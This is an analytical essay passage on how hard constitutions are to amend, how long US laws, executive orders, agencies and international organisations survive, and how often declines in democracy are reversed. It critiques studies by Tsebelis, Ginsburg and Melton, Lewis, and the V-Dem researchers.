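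The index also leaves out preferences, which Tsebelis regrets but considers unavoidable in a comparison of this size. Rules that would hold back a divided parliament did not constrain Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, which until 1994 had enough seats to amend the constitution whenever it liked. A governing party in Hungary later used its two-thirds majority in the same way.

The score doesn't account for the size of the voting bodies either, although Dixon and Holden calculate that it has made a large difference in the United States. Because Congress has grown and there are more states, they estimate that thresholds of 53% of the House, 59% of the Senate and 62% of the state legislatures would make amendment as hard today as it was originally. The actual thresholds are still two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the states, so a score based on them would show no change in rigidity.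 In their model, several failed amendments would probably have passed if Congress and the number of states had not grown.

A single score per country also cannot show differences between provisions. Some constitutions forbid amending certain articles or set a stricter procedure for them, and Tsebelis's index leaves out these special rules. Other important arrangements are not in the constitution. France sets its electoral system by ordinary law, and switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986. Slovenia's constitution requires a two-thirds majority to change the electoral system. Judging how easily a country could reverse a particular arrangement requires knowing the rule for that arrangement, which can be very different from the general amendment rule.

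### Whether strict rules make amendments rarer

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 current and former constitutions and found no statistically significant effect of the amendment procedure on how often countries amended them. In some estimates, contrary to expectation, higher vote thresholds were associated with more frequent amendment. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. They interpret this rate as a measure of *amendment culture*, meaning people's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, regardless of the issue.

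The United Kingdom is the usual example of such a culture. Parliament can change any constitutional rule by simple majority, but Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) argue in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* that politicians hold back because custom obliges them to.

Tsebelis objects that a past amendment rate measures what people did, not what they thought. Most democracies that replaced their constitutions kept the same amendment rules, so a country that seldom amended the old constitution and seldom amends the new one may simply have had strict rules throughout. He also argues that including a past value of the outcome among its causes tends to hide the effects of the other causes. To show this, he generated artificial data in which three amendment rules had true effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the past amendment rate had an effect of 0.8. A regression on 100 artificial countries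 estimated the effects of the rules at −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01, and the effect of the past rate at 0.98. The overestimate for the past rate supports his objection. The estimates for the rules are weaker evidence, because their standard errors are 0.5 to 0.9 and noise alone could easily have put them this far from the true effects.

His last objection is that Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where rulers may ignore the constitution and its amendment rule. This would make amendment rules look less important than they are in countries that follow them.

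Tsebelis therefore used only the 94 countries that counted as democracies in 2013, and only their democratic years. He compared each country's rigidity score with the share of those years in which it had amended its constitution. Countries one standard deviation more rigid had amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower (standardized coefficient −0.335, *p* = 0.0003). *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* gives updated estimates for 103 countries. In these, a country with an average score has an amendment in about one year out of four. Adding a referendum, which raises the score by 0.5, lowers the predicted rate to about one year in nine.

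This is a substantial effect, but the scores explain only about 11% of the variation between countries. With only one explanatory variable, that share is the square of the standardized coefficient, which is 0.335 here. The other 89% comes from other sources, such as politics, habit, demand for change or errors in the index.

The size of the effect also helps reconcile some of the conflicting studies. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) lists six studies that found that rigid rules reduce amendments and four, including those of Lorenz and of Rasch and Congleton, that found no effect. If the true correlation is about −0.335, a study of 34 countries that observed exactly that value would just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a study of 17 countries would miss it by a wide margin.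 A null result from a sample this small is therefore weak evidence against Tsebelis. Small sample size does not explain Ginsburg and Melton's null result, since they had 790 constitutions.

Tsebelis's comparison has a weakness much like the one he finds in theirs. Just as past amendment rates may reflect rules as well as habits, current rules may reflect habits. A country whose people dislike constitutional change may write a strict amendment rule and also rarely amend its constitution, so the two would be correlated even if the rule had no effect. Comparing a country's amendment rates before and after it changed its rule would be more informative, because its culture would be roughly the same in both periods. The United Kingdom, Turkey and Taiwan all made such a change, but Tsebelis counted only the years after it, and three countries would be too few to settle the question.

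### Flexible constitutions that nobody amends

Tsebelis thinks earlier researchers were looking for the wrong pattern. Important amendments are impossible if the core is large, whatever else is happening in the country. A small core allows them, but people may not want any. Flexibility is therefore necessary but not sufficient for frequent important amendments. Amendment rates should range from low to high among flexible constitutions, and this range should narrow as rigidity increases, until only low rates remain.

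He also expects the pattern to be clearer for important amendments, since politicians calculate more carefully when more is at stake. A study of the US Congress by Howell and colleagues (2000) found a similar pattern for ordinary laws. Divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30%, but the number of trivial ones rose.

To test this, Tsebelis asked experts on each country to sort its amendments into insignificant, significant and fundamental, and used the median answer where several replied. Where no expert replied, his own team rated the amendments, which is a drawback because the team knew what the theory predicted. He then estimated how rigidity affects both the average amendment rate and the spread around it.

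Amendment rates vary less as rigidity rises. *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* estimates that adding 0.5 to a country's rigidity score reduces the variance in amendment rates by 37% if all amendments count, by nearly two-thirds if only significant and fundamental ones do, and by 94% if only fundamental ones do. The 37% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.105), but the other reductions are too large for that.

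Rigidity accounts for less of the variation between countries in the average amendment rate as the count narrows to more important amendments: about 9% for all amendments, 7% for significant and fundamental ones together, and 4% for fundamental ones alone. The overall result still gets stronger because of the change in the spread of rates.

But the spread would also narrow simply because an amendment rate cannot fall below zero, which leaves countries little room to differ when the average is close to zero. Suppose every country with a flexible constitution has a 40% chance of an amendment each year, and every country with a rigid one has a 5% chance. After 30 years, chance alone would give the flexible countries' observed rates a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points and the rigid countries' about 4. The variance would be 80% lower among the rigid countries, even though the countries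 within each group are identical. This problem is worst for fundamental amendments, which are rare everywhere and for which Tsebelis's result looks strongest.

His theory thus predicts the narrowing, but so do many others. Looking for countries that have very rigid constitutions but often make important amendments would be more informative, because a theory on which flexibility is necessary allows for few of them.

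### What the text leaves out

The legal scholar Richard Albert thinks rankings of amendment difficulty are "doomed to failure" and may not be worth attempting. He argues in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that nearly all such studies rely on the written rules, which are too narrow a basis for judging how hard amendment is. People may revere a constitution and refuse to amend it. Politicians may change the amendment rules in practice without changing the text. The difficulty can also vary over time, and a country's amendment culture may speed up change, divert it into other channels or stop it.

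Practice can depart from the text, as it did in France in 1962. President de Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly and put the change to a referendum on his own initiative, although the constitution required a proposal from the government or from both houses of parliament. Most French constitutional scholars called this unconstitutional. Voters approved the change, and Tsebelis reports that the critics then accepted it because, in their view, the people had cured any irregularity. A score based on the amendment article would have overstated how hard this change was to make.

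The text can also mislead about how a hurdle works in practice, even when everyone follows it. Almost half of Greece's score of 1.10 comes from the requirement that a newly elected parliament vote again, which the drafters meant to give the people a say. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, constitutional questions normally play no part in Greek elections, so the intervening election lengthens the process but does little to put the amendment before voters. In their view, amendment is difficult mainly because the parties distrust each other, and the required majorities and a five-year wait between revisions make this worse.

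Tsebelis accepts that unwritten factors may matter more than the text in any one country. But if these factors make amendment easier in some countries and harder in others, and are unrelated to the written rules, their effects should cancel out over a large sample. In another of his simulations, the written rules have a standard deviation of 2, the unwritten factors have a standard deviation of 5, and the true effect of the written rules on amendments is −0.6. A sample of five artificial countries gives an estimate of −1.39, but a sample of 100 gives −0.62.

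This defence supports studying the average effect of rules, but it gives little support to ranking countries, which is what Albert objects to. In the simulation, the written rules account for only 14% of the variation in how hard amendment really is. Of any two countries, the one with the stricter text would actually be the more rigid about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The defence also assumes that unwritten factors are unrelated to the written ones. If countries that revere their constitutions also tend to write strict rules, a larger sample won't remove the error.

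A better answer to Albert would be to measure culture directly. Tarabar and Young's *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (2019) does this with survey-based indices, covering up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies that are uncomfortable with uncertainty amended them less. Once the analysis included these indices, the amendment rate of the previous constitution no longer had a robust effect, so the indices seem to capture much of what that rate measures. Tsebelis doubts the results because he thinks individualism should also make people resist taxes, yet in 28 democracies the more individualistic countries collected more income tax. But this casts doubt only on the prediction about taxes, not on the finding about amendments.

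Blake and colleagues looked instead at social capital, which they measured by political trust, membership of groups, and civic activism such as signing petitions. They argue that social capital makes cooperation easier, which helps reformers overcome strict rules. Tsebelis reanalysed 57 of the countries using all three measures and his own index of rigidity. Rigidity and civic activism both predicted the overall amendment rate, in opposite directions, and the four measures together accounted for 21% of its variation. For significant and fundamental amendments, only rigidity had a statistically significant effect. Rules therefore still matter after allowing for these measures of culture, but civic activism explains some of the variation in the overall rate that rules do not.

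### Using the amendment rate itself

Other researchers measure entrenchment by the observed amendment rate instead of the formal rules. Versteeg and Zackin, who did so in a 2016 study of constitutional design, argue that the rules are an unreliable guide because political norms alter their effect too much. Marshfield (2018) recommends the same measure because it presumably reflects both the formal barriers and people's attitudes to amendment.

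The measure is useful for describing how stable a constitutional text has been. It has the same flaw as a measure of entrenchment that age has for a statute, because a constitution that everyone likes and one that nobody can change will both have a rate of zero. It also can't be used to predict anything about a new constitution, which has no amendment record yet.

Amendment rates and rigidity scores do not measure how often countries reverse parts of their constitutions. The overall rate counts an amendment that adds a right, creates a court or corrects a reference to an old statute the same as one that repeals an established provision. Tsebelis's three categories sort amendments by importance, not by whether they reversed anything. Using these data to estimate the chance of reversal therefore requires assuming that rules that hinder amendment in general hinder repeal about as much. This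 may be wrong where an existing provision has created supporters who would defend it, since repeal would then face opposition that a new provision would not.

Comparing a constitution's rigidity with its actual amendment rate can be more informative than using either measure alone. Tsebelis subtracts the amendment rate predicted from rigidity from the actual rate and calls the difference *time inconsistency*. A large positive difference means that later generations have changed the constitution more often than its founders' rules would suggest. In earlier work with cruder measures of rigidity, he found that this happens more with long constitutions. One possible reason is that a long text contains more details that later governments need to change. If so, a strict amendment rule may protect a short list of basic principles better than a detailed code.

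## How long constitutions, laws and public bodies last

Frequent amendment can help a constitution to last. Norway has had the same constitution since 1814, and only the United States has an older written national constitution. Norwegians have made 316 amendments to it, in 67 different years, according to The Local.

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last a median of 19 years, but an earlier paper of theirs gives a mean of only 17. A few very old constitutions should pull the mean above the median. If constitutions faced the same risk of ending every year, a median of 19 years would imply a mean of about 27. The mean of 17 probably averages the ages that constitutions have reached so far, including young ones still in force.

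According to Elkins and colleagues, most of the danger to a constitution comes from wars, other crises and ambitious executives. They also find that three design features help a constitution survive: detail, flexibility and inclusion, which means that many people took part in adopting the constitution and have a say under it.

Easy amendment helps a constitution last, because politicians can resolve a crisis by changing one provision instead of replacing the whole document. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a crisis that makes one provision intolerable. Where amendment is easy, politicians amend the provision in 90% of crises and replace the constitution in the other 10%. Where it is hard, they amend in 40% and replace in 60%. The annual chance of replacement is then 0.5% in the first country and 3% in the second, which gives half-lives of about 139 and 23 years. The provision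 that caused the crisis disappears equally often in both countries. A constitution's age is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to amend, and someone who wants to protect one provision gains nothing from the longer life of a flexible constitution.

The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* reports that long-lived constitutions tend to have judicial review and a relatively low threshold for amendment. Ginsburg and Melton later found, however, that amendment procedures have no detectable effect on how often countries amend. If so, a low threshold is unlikely to prolong a constitution's life by making amendments more frequent. But the flexibility score that the same scholars used in 2009 also drew on a country's social and economic conditions, so it may have identified countries where politicians agree easily. The United States is the great exception to the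 theory, because its constitution has lasted even though a small group wrote it, it contains little detail and it is very hard to amend. The courts may have supplied some of the missing flexibility by reinterpreting it.

### Laws and programmes

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished those that ended from those that Congress restructured. Both outcomes were common, as were large changes in funding, although American political scientists used to assume that federal programmes were almost impossible to end. Congress was most likely to transform, cut or end a programme when its partisan make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had enacted the programme.

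Repeals of major laws are harder to study because no official publication lists them. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead compiled their own list for 1877 to 2012 from old newspapers and reference books (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, 2015). Repeals came in bursts, typically when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. Ragusa and Birkhead think party strength matters more for repealing laws than for making them.

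A list of repealed laws shows when repeals happened, but not how likely a law is to be repealed, because it leaves out the laws that survived. If Congress repealed five major laws in one decade and ten in the next, but twice as many were in force in the second decade, the risk to each law would be the same in both.

The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, shows how hard it can be to say whether a law has survived. Republicans took control of Congress and the White House in 2017, after six years of promising repeal and more than fifty symbolic votes for it, but failed to repeal most of the law. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* examines why the law was so durable. But Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect, and attributes this partly to trade-offs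 between getting the law enacted and entrenching it. A dataset that recorded only whether the statute was in force would count the whole law as having survived.

### Executive orders

About 74% of the nearly 6,500 executive orders that presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021 have never been revoked. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government, and it ought to be the easiest of these institutions to reverse, since a new president can revoke it by signing another.

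Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, explains how long an executive order lasts partly by its fixed characteristics and partly by later politics. Presidents revoke about 11% of non-ceremonial orders in the next full presidential term. The chance of revocation is roughly 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president comes from the other party, and 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

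Losing 11% of orders in four years amounts to a hazard of about 2.9% a year. At that rate, half of all orders would be gone within 24 years. Only about a quarter have gone, in a record that goes back to 1937, so the hazard must fall steeply once an order has survived the next term.

Some executive orders survive only because they have been forgotten. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as obsolete or inactive. These orders would have looked durable until then, and each revocation counted as a reversal even though nothing of substance had changed.

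Other orders last because revoking them would achieve little. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders that give away, move or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, that the government had lent to local police. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received, because they had returned the equipment within six months of the recall and the Defense Department had scrapped most of it.

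### Are government agencies immortal?

Herbert Kaufman's book *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976) is the usual source for the belief that public bodies hardly ever end. Kaufman compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973, 421 in all, and found that only 27 had ended. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) followed 426 agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had ended by the close of 1997, although Lewis gives the share as 62%.

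Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Every agency on Kaufman's 1973 list still existed that year, so only the 175 on his 1923 list could have died. The 27 deaths are 15% of those, not 6%. Kaufman's method also missed every agency created and abolished between the two dates, and it left out bodies outside the executive departments, which may be more fragile.

Even after this correction, the two studies found very different rates of endings. The agencies on Kaufman's 1923 list ended at about 0.3% a year. Lewis's ended at 3.8% a year (251 endings in 6,550 agency-years), which gives a half-life of about 18 years. One reason is that Lewis followed agencies from their first year, whereas those on Kaufman's list had already survived for some time, in many cases through the years when agencies are most at risk.

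Estimates of how long agencies last also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappears with all its functions, but also if its name, location and functions all change, even though its staff and some of its work carry on. In 1995 Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. That year it also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, but gave its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the legal authority for it. The risk of termination was also about two and a half times as high in wartime, which Lewis attributes to presidents moving functions around to mobilise. This suggests that many of the 251 endings were reorganisations. Lewis's count is therefore a sound measure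 of how long an agency keeps its identity, but a poor measure of how long the government keeps doing the agency's work.

Politics still made a large difference to whether agencies survived. An agency's risk of being terminated at any given time was about 67% higher when the sitting president and the president in office at its creation belonged to different parties. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Lewis calculates that it more than tripled when unified control passed from the party that had created the agency to its rival. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

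USAID, the American foreign aid agency, fits this pattern. It was founded in 1961, when Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and it stopped running aid programmes in July 2025, when Republicans held all three. The State Department took over the remaining programmes. But USAID survived two earlier periods of unified Republican control, in 2003–2006 and 2017–2018, so party control alone cannot explain the timing.

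### Whether age protects an agency

The economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, because it gains supporters among the people it serves. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected a different pattern. In their model, politicians don't know at first whether an agency is incompetent or disloyal, and learn mostly from rare, highly visible failures. Closing an agency takes effort and is hard to undo, so they wait for evidence. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise as failures come to light, and fall again once most of the bad agencies have gone.

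In a study of 395 of Lewis's agencies, the estimated hazard of termination rises to a peak at around five years and then declines. The early rise is less certain than the smooth curves suggest. When each year is estimated separately, the hazard in the first year is about half that in the fifth, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The decline is also uneven, with the hazard at eighteen and nineteen years about as high as at five.

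Increasing returns or the early loss of fragile agencies would explain the decline in risk after year five just as well, so the curve can't show what protects old agencies. It does count against Downs's claim, which implies that agencies are at greatest risk right after they are founded.

The other main finding is that budget deficits protect agencies. An additional $100 billion of deficit lowers the estimated hazard of termination by about a third. Closing an agency brings immediate costs, such as severance pay and concessions to its supporters, and much of its work continues elsewhere, although politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, cited an official study estimating that an earlier proposal to do so would have saved $3.5 million, by eliminating the secretary's own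 office and staff.

### International organisations

International organisations have a longer record than American agencies. Of 561 founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but 11 of the 24 founded before 1900 were still operating.

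As with agencies, the number that ended depends on whether replacements and mergers count. Of the 218 international organisations counted as having ended, 61 were replaced by a successor, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined another body. Only about 110, a fifth of all those founded, ended because their members dissolved them, their treaties expired or they fell into disuse. Security organisations ended for good more often than bodies for technical and scientific cooperation, which tended to have successors.

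The risk that an international organisation will end has also varied greatly over time. About 29% of the organisations that existed in the 1940s ended in that decade, or roughly 3.4% a year. The figure was 5% in the 1980s (roughly 0.5% a year) and 18% in the 1990s (roughly 2% a year). *What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) finds that external shocks are a leading reason that these organisations end. A forecaster in 1989 who relied on the previous ten years would have expected half of the organisations to survive for well over a century, but the annual rate of endings roughly quadrupled in the 1990s.

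Larger international organisations die at a considerably lower rate than minor ones. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, identify only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815. Organisations with many members also last longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members.

Many organisations exist without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined international economic organisations with their own secretariats since 1950. About 52% were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their goals. Another 38% were zombies, which kept operating without much progress, and 10% were dead. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had freedom to act and were in places that attracted good staff.

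Standard datasets can miss an organisation's collapse. One lists a Central American organisation as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992, although it folded after 1973 and a successor did not appear until 1993. Whether an organisation counts as a "zombie", one that still operates but makes little progress towards its goals, depends on which goals the researcher has in mind. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, made little progress in freeing trade but developed what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

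Dormant organisations can also revive, so researchers can be wrong to treat inactivity as a sign that an organisation is about to end. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic grouping of North African states, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that members may find dormancy useful because it preserves legal authority and institutional memory at little cost. The body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe had lost its main purpose by the late 1950s, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which now covers economic policy much more broadly.

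In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, and President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that an organisation is more likely to cease to exist when a larger share of its members leave. But organisations tend to survive when a region's dominant power leaves, and many such powers later return, often after reforms. The study's data end in 2015, before the world's largest economy left so many bodies at once, so the pattern may not hold for organisations that depended on American money.

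### Comparing the rates

| Institutions | What counts as an end | Result | Approximate annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions since 1789 | Replacement | Half last more than 19 years | 3.6%, if constant |
| US domestic programmes created 1971–2003 | Termination, separate from restructuring | Both common | – |
| Major US laws, 1877–2012 | Repeal | Repeals come in bursts | None, as surviving laws are not counted |
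| US executive orders, 1937–2021 | Revocation | 26% revoked, 11% in the next term | 2.9% in the next term |
| US agencies on Kaufman's 1923 list | Gone by 1973 | 27 of 175 | 0.3% |
| US agencies created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | Loss of functions or of identity | 251 of 426 | 3.8% |
| International organisations founded 1815–2005 | Dissolution, expiry, disuse, merger or succession | 218 of 561 | 0.5% (1980s) to 3.4% (1940s) |
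| International economic organisations since 1950 | No meetings or visible activity | 10% dead, 38% zombies | None, as these are shares by status |

Constitutions, executive orders in their first years and American agencies all have around a 3% or 4% chance of ending each year. The similarity probably means little, because a new constitution can transform a country, while a new agency may keep the same staff in the same offices. The rates in the two agency studies also differ by a factor of eleven within a single government, which is more than the difference between agencies and constitutions.

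### Satisfaction, neglect and entrenchment

Reagan's 360 orders clearly survived because people neglected them, but how long an institution lasts seldom shows so plainly whether people liked it, overlooked it or could not end it.

Changes of government help a little in showing whether an institution is hard to reverse. Agencies are more likely to be abolished under a president from a different party than the one that founded them, so some must have survived earlier because their supporters were in office. But an agency that outlasts a president from the other party may still be popular or unnoticed. A Republican president has no particular reason to abolish a weather service just because Democrats founded it. The failed repeal of the Affordable Care Act is better evidence of entrenchment, because Republicans had promised to repeal it and controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress.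 But some Republicans may have preferred the law to any replacement on offer.

Lists of institutions that a party has publicly promised to abolish would be more informative than lifespans, because every institution listed has faced an open call for its abolition. In 1994 Republicans targeted three scientific agencies in the Interior Department. Once in control of Congress, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines and merged the National Biological Service into the third target, the Geological Survey, which survived. They also tried and failed to abolish the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy. Of these six targets, only the Bureau of Mines lost both its existence and most of its functions. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the promises may have been made only to signal a position.

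## How often changes of political regime are reversed

Almost every political regime has opponents who openly want it gone, so a regime is unlikely to survive just because nobody bothered to remove it. The more than 360 old executive orders that Ronald Reagan revoked at once in 1986 had survived through that kind of neglect. The harder problem in measuring reversals of regime change is deciding when a regime has ended. Researchers disagree about whether a new regime begins when a king hands over to his son, a junta holds an election, or an elected president fills the courts with loyalists one judge at a time.

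### Three ways to date a regime

The Polity project scores countries each year from −10, for full autocracy, to +10, for full democracy. Its durability count is the number of years since the score last moved by three points or more within three years, or since the end of a period without stable institutions. A quick move in either direction resets the count, so a democracy that improves rapidly starts again at zero. But a slow decline may never reset it, even if a country loses one point every two years and falls from +8 to −2 in twenty years.

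Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), instead define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences their choices. A regime lasts as long as the same group stays in control. When one dictatorship replaces another, the regime has changed even if the country is no more or less free. Such changes make up about half of the regime changes in their data.

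The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project records episodes when a country becomes more or less democratic. Its electoral democracy index combines experts' ratings of elections and political freedoms into a score from 0 to 1. *Autocratization* begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts as an episode if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without a change of 0.01. Democratization follows the same rules, with rises and falls swapped. Only about 32% of these episodes lead to a transition from one type of regime to another, according to Our World in Data (2026), so many would not appear in a list of regime changes.

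Argentina shows how much the choice of coding rules can affect whether a reversal is counted. Its army barred the Peronists, the biggest party, from the 1958 election, overthrew the elected government in 1962, and stepped back after another restricted election in 1963. Geddes and her co-authors treat 1958 to 1966 as a single autocratic regime because the army decided who was allowed to win throughout. V-Dem's index falls from 0.49 in 1962 to 0.27 in 1963, then rises to 0.51 in 1964. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) therefore records a decline and a full recovery within two years, while Geddes and her co-authors record no change of regime in that period.

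### Regimes founded in revolution

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky, Way and Casey, 2020) examined authoritarian regimes from 1900 to 2015 and found that those born in violent social revolution were especially durable, even after controlling for national income and other influences on survival. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years. By 2015 the revolutionary regimes in China, Vietnam and Cuba had each lasted more than half a century, despite economic failure and the hostility of stronger powers.

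In their explanation, revolutionary governments provoke civil war or invasion by attacking powerful interests at home and abroad. To survive, these governments build a disciplined ruling party and a loyal army and police force. They also destroy the institutions from which opponents might organise, such as the old army, the landowning class and the church. When an economic crisis comes later, the ruling elite is united and its rivals have no base from which to challenge it.

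War also removes revolutionary regimes when they lose. The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in 1975 and lost it to a Vietnamese invasion less than four years later. The regimes that survive such wars may have been stronger from the beginning, in which case war eliminated weak regimes more than it strengthened the survivors. Evidence that the survivors' parties and armies became more cohesive during the war, rather than being cohesive already, would support the theory.

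The comparison also rests on only about twenty revolutionary regimes, many of them communist one-party states, so it is hard to separate the effect of revolution from the effects of ideology or Soviet help. In addition, a government that falls within months may not have had time to change society enough for historians to call it revolutionary. If researchers leave such cases out, revolutionary regimes will look more durable than they were.

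### Whether democracies grow safer with age

Old democracies break down less often than new ones, but, as with old agencies, this may be because the fragile ones have already broken down. Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, addressed this by distinguishing democracies that survive because they are consolidated from unconsolidated ones that have survived because of favourable circumstances. Medical statisticians use similar models for diseases in which some patients are cured and others have not yet relapsed.

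Svolik found that a country's level of economic development, type of executive and type of authoritarian past affected whether its democracy consolidated, but not when an unconsolidated democracy broke down. Only recessions were associated with the risk of breakdown in unconsolidated democracies. Svolik also found that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of early breakdown and overestimated the risk of late breakdown.

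If half of 100 new democracies never fail and each of the others has an 8% chance of failing every year, about 59 are left after twenty years, and only nine of those are still at risk. A forecaster who applied the first year's overall failure rate of 4% would expect two or three failures in the next year, but the correct expectation is less than one. A recession then would threaten only those nine, though nobody could identify them by age.

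The later paper *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014) distinguished military coups from takeovers by elected leaders, and looked for an age after which a new democracy's risk of breakdown drops and stays low. The risk of coups did drop in this way, but the risk of takeovers by incumbents did not. Sorting alone can't easily explain this difference, because if generally fragile democracies simply broke down early, both risks should fall among the survivors. The result suggests that something specific changes in relations between soldiers and civilians, though a model designed to detect a single drop may also show one when the risk declines smoothly.

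The recent decline of democracy in the United States fits the finding that a democracy's age gives it little protection against elected leaders. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classifies the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds checks on the executive and the rule of law to the electoral measure, has fallen by 0.218 since 2023. This is a steep decline, but the electoral parts of the score have stayed stable, and V-Dem still counts the country as a democracy.

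### How many declines in democracy are reversed

A *U-turn* is a decline in democracy closely followed by, and linked to, a recovery. In Nord and colleagues' data, the recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline and raise the electoral index by at least 0.10. It does not have to reach the original level or last any minimum time. Of 204 declines that finished between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) became U-turns. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s (66 of 158) and 70% afterwards (32 of 46).

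The version of the study published in 2025 raises these figures to 52% and 73%. The 52% represents 102 U-turns among 198 episodes from 1900 to 2023 (Nord 2025). The newer data cover an extra year but contain fewer finished episodes, because V-Dem recalculates its scores for every year whenever it updates them. The rise from 48% to 52% may therefore be due more to revised scores for past years than to new recoveries.

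Countries that recovered usually regained most of what they had lost. In the average U-turn, the index fell by 0.24 over about three years, stayed low for a little over two, and rose by 0.27 over nearly four. It finished within 0.10 of its starting level in 68 of the 98 cases, at least 0.10 higher in 23, and at least 0.10 lower in 7. Those seven began at 0.562 on average, fell to 0.141 and recovered to 0.303, so they regained 38% of what they had lost. These figures exclude declines that were never reversed.

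The 70% figure for recent decades leaves out the 40 declines that were still under way in 2022. If none of them becomes a U-turn, the recent share falls to 37%. If all of them do, it rises to 84%. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of them might become U-turns, but this assumes that unfinished declines will do so at the same rate as finished ones.

That is doubtful because of how V-Dem decides that a decline has finished. If a country's score stops falling in 2019 and rises by 0.03 in 2020, the episode ends at once, but if the score stays flat, the episode takes five years to count as finished. Quick recoveries therefore enter the recent figures sooner than stable autocracies do. Autocratization stopped in Comoros in 2020 and in Bangladesh and Tanzania in 2021, but V-Dem listed all three as ongoing cases until *Democracy Report 2026*. All three had stayed at low levels of democracy.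 Of the eleven countries that left the list in that report, only Mauritius has so far recovered enough to qualify as a U-turn.

This delay hardly affects the figure for the years before the mid-1990s, so it probably explains part of the rise from 42% to 70%. But the rise may also be partly real. During the Cold War, foreign powers often supported authoritarian governments, including those of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, and such support has since become less common.

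The five-year rule, by contrast, lowers the share of reversals because it excludes slow ones. Argentina's last dictatorship ended in 1983, but it is not counted as part of a U-turn because the recovery began six years after the decline ended. The rule is meant to identify recoveries that were reactions to the decline, although Nord and colleagues did not check this link in every case. Measuring how often autocratization is eventually reversed would require following countries for longer, and would produce a higher share.

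Of the 98 U-turns, 54 began in countries that were already autocracies. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then returns to its usual level of repression can qualify. So can a country that loses its democracy and regains only part of what it lost. Tunisia was a democracy until President Kais Saïed seized extra powers in 2021. It qualified once elections resumed, although most parties boycotted them and they were meant to legitimise his rule. *Democracy Report 2026* calls this a "technical" U-turn.

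The results are less encouraging if we count only declines that began in democracies. Nord and Lindberg (2025) found 64 of these between 1994 and 2023, 49 of which had a known outcome. Democracy broke down in 40 of the 49. By their figures, it later returned through a U-turn in 54% of the breakdowns, or 42% of all declines with a known outcome.

### Recoveries that did not hold

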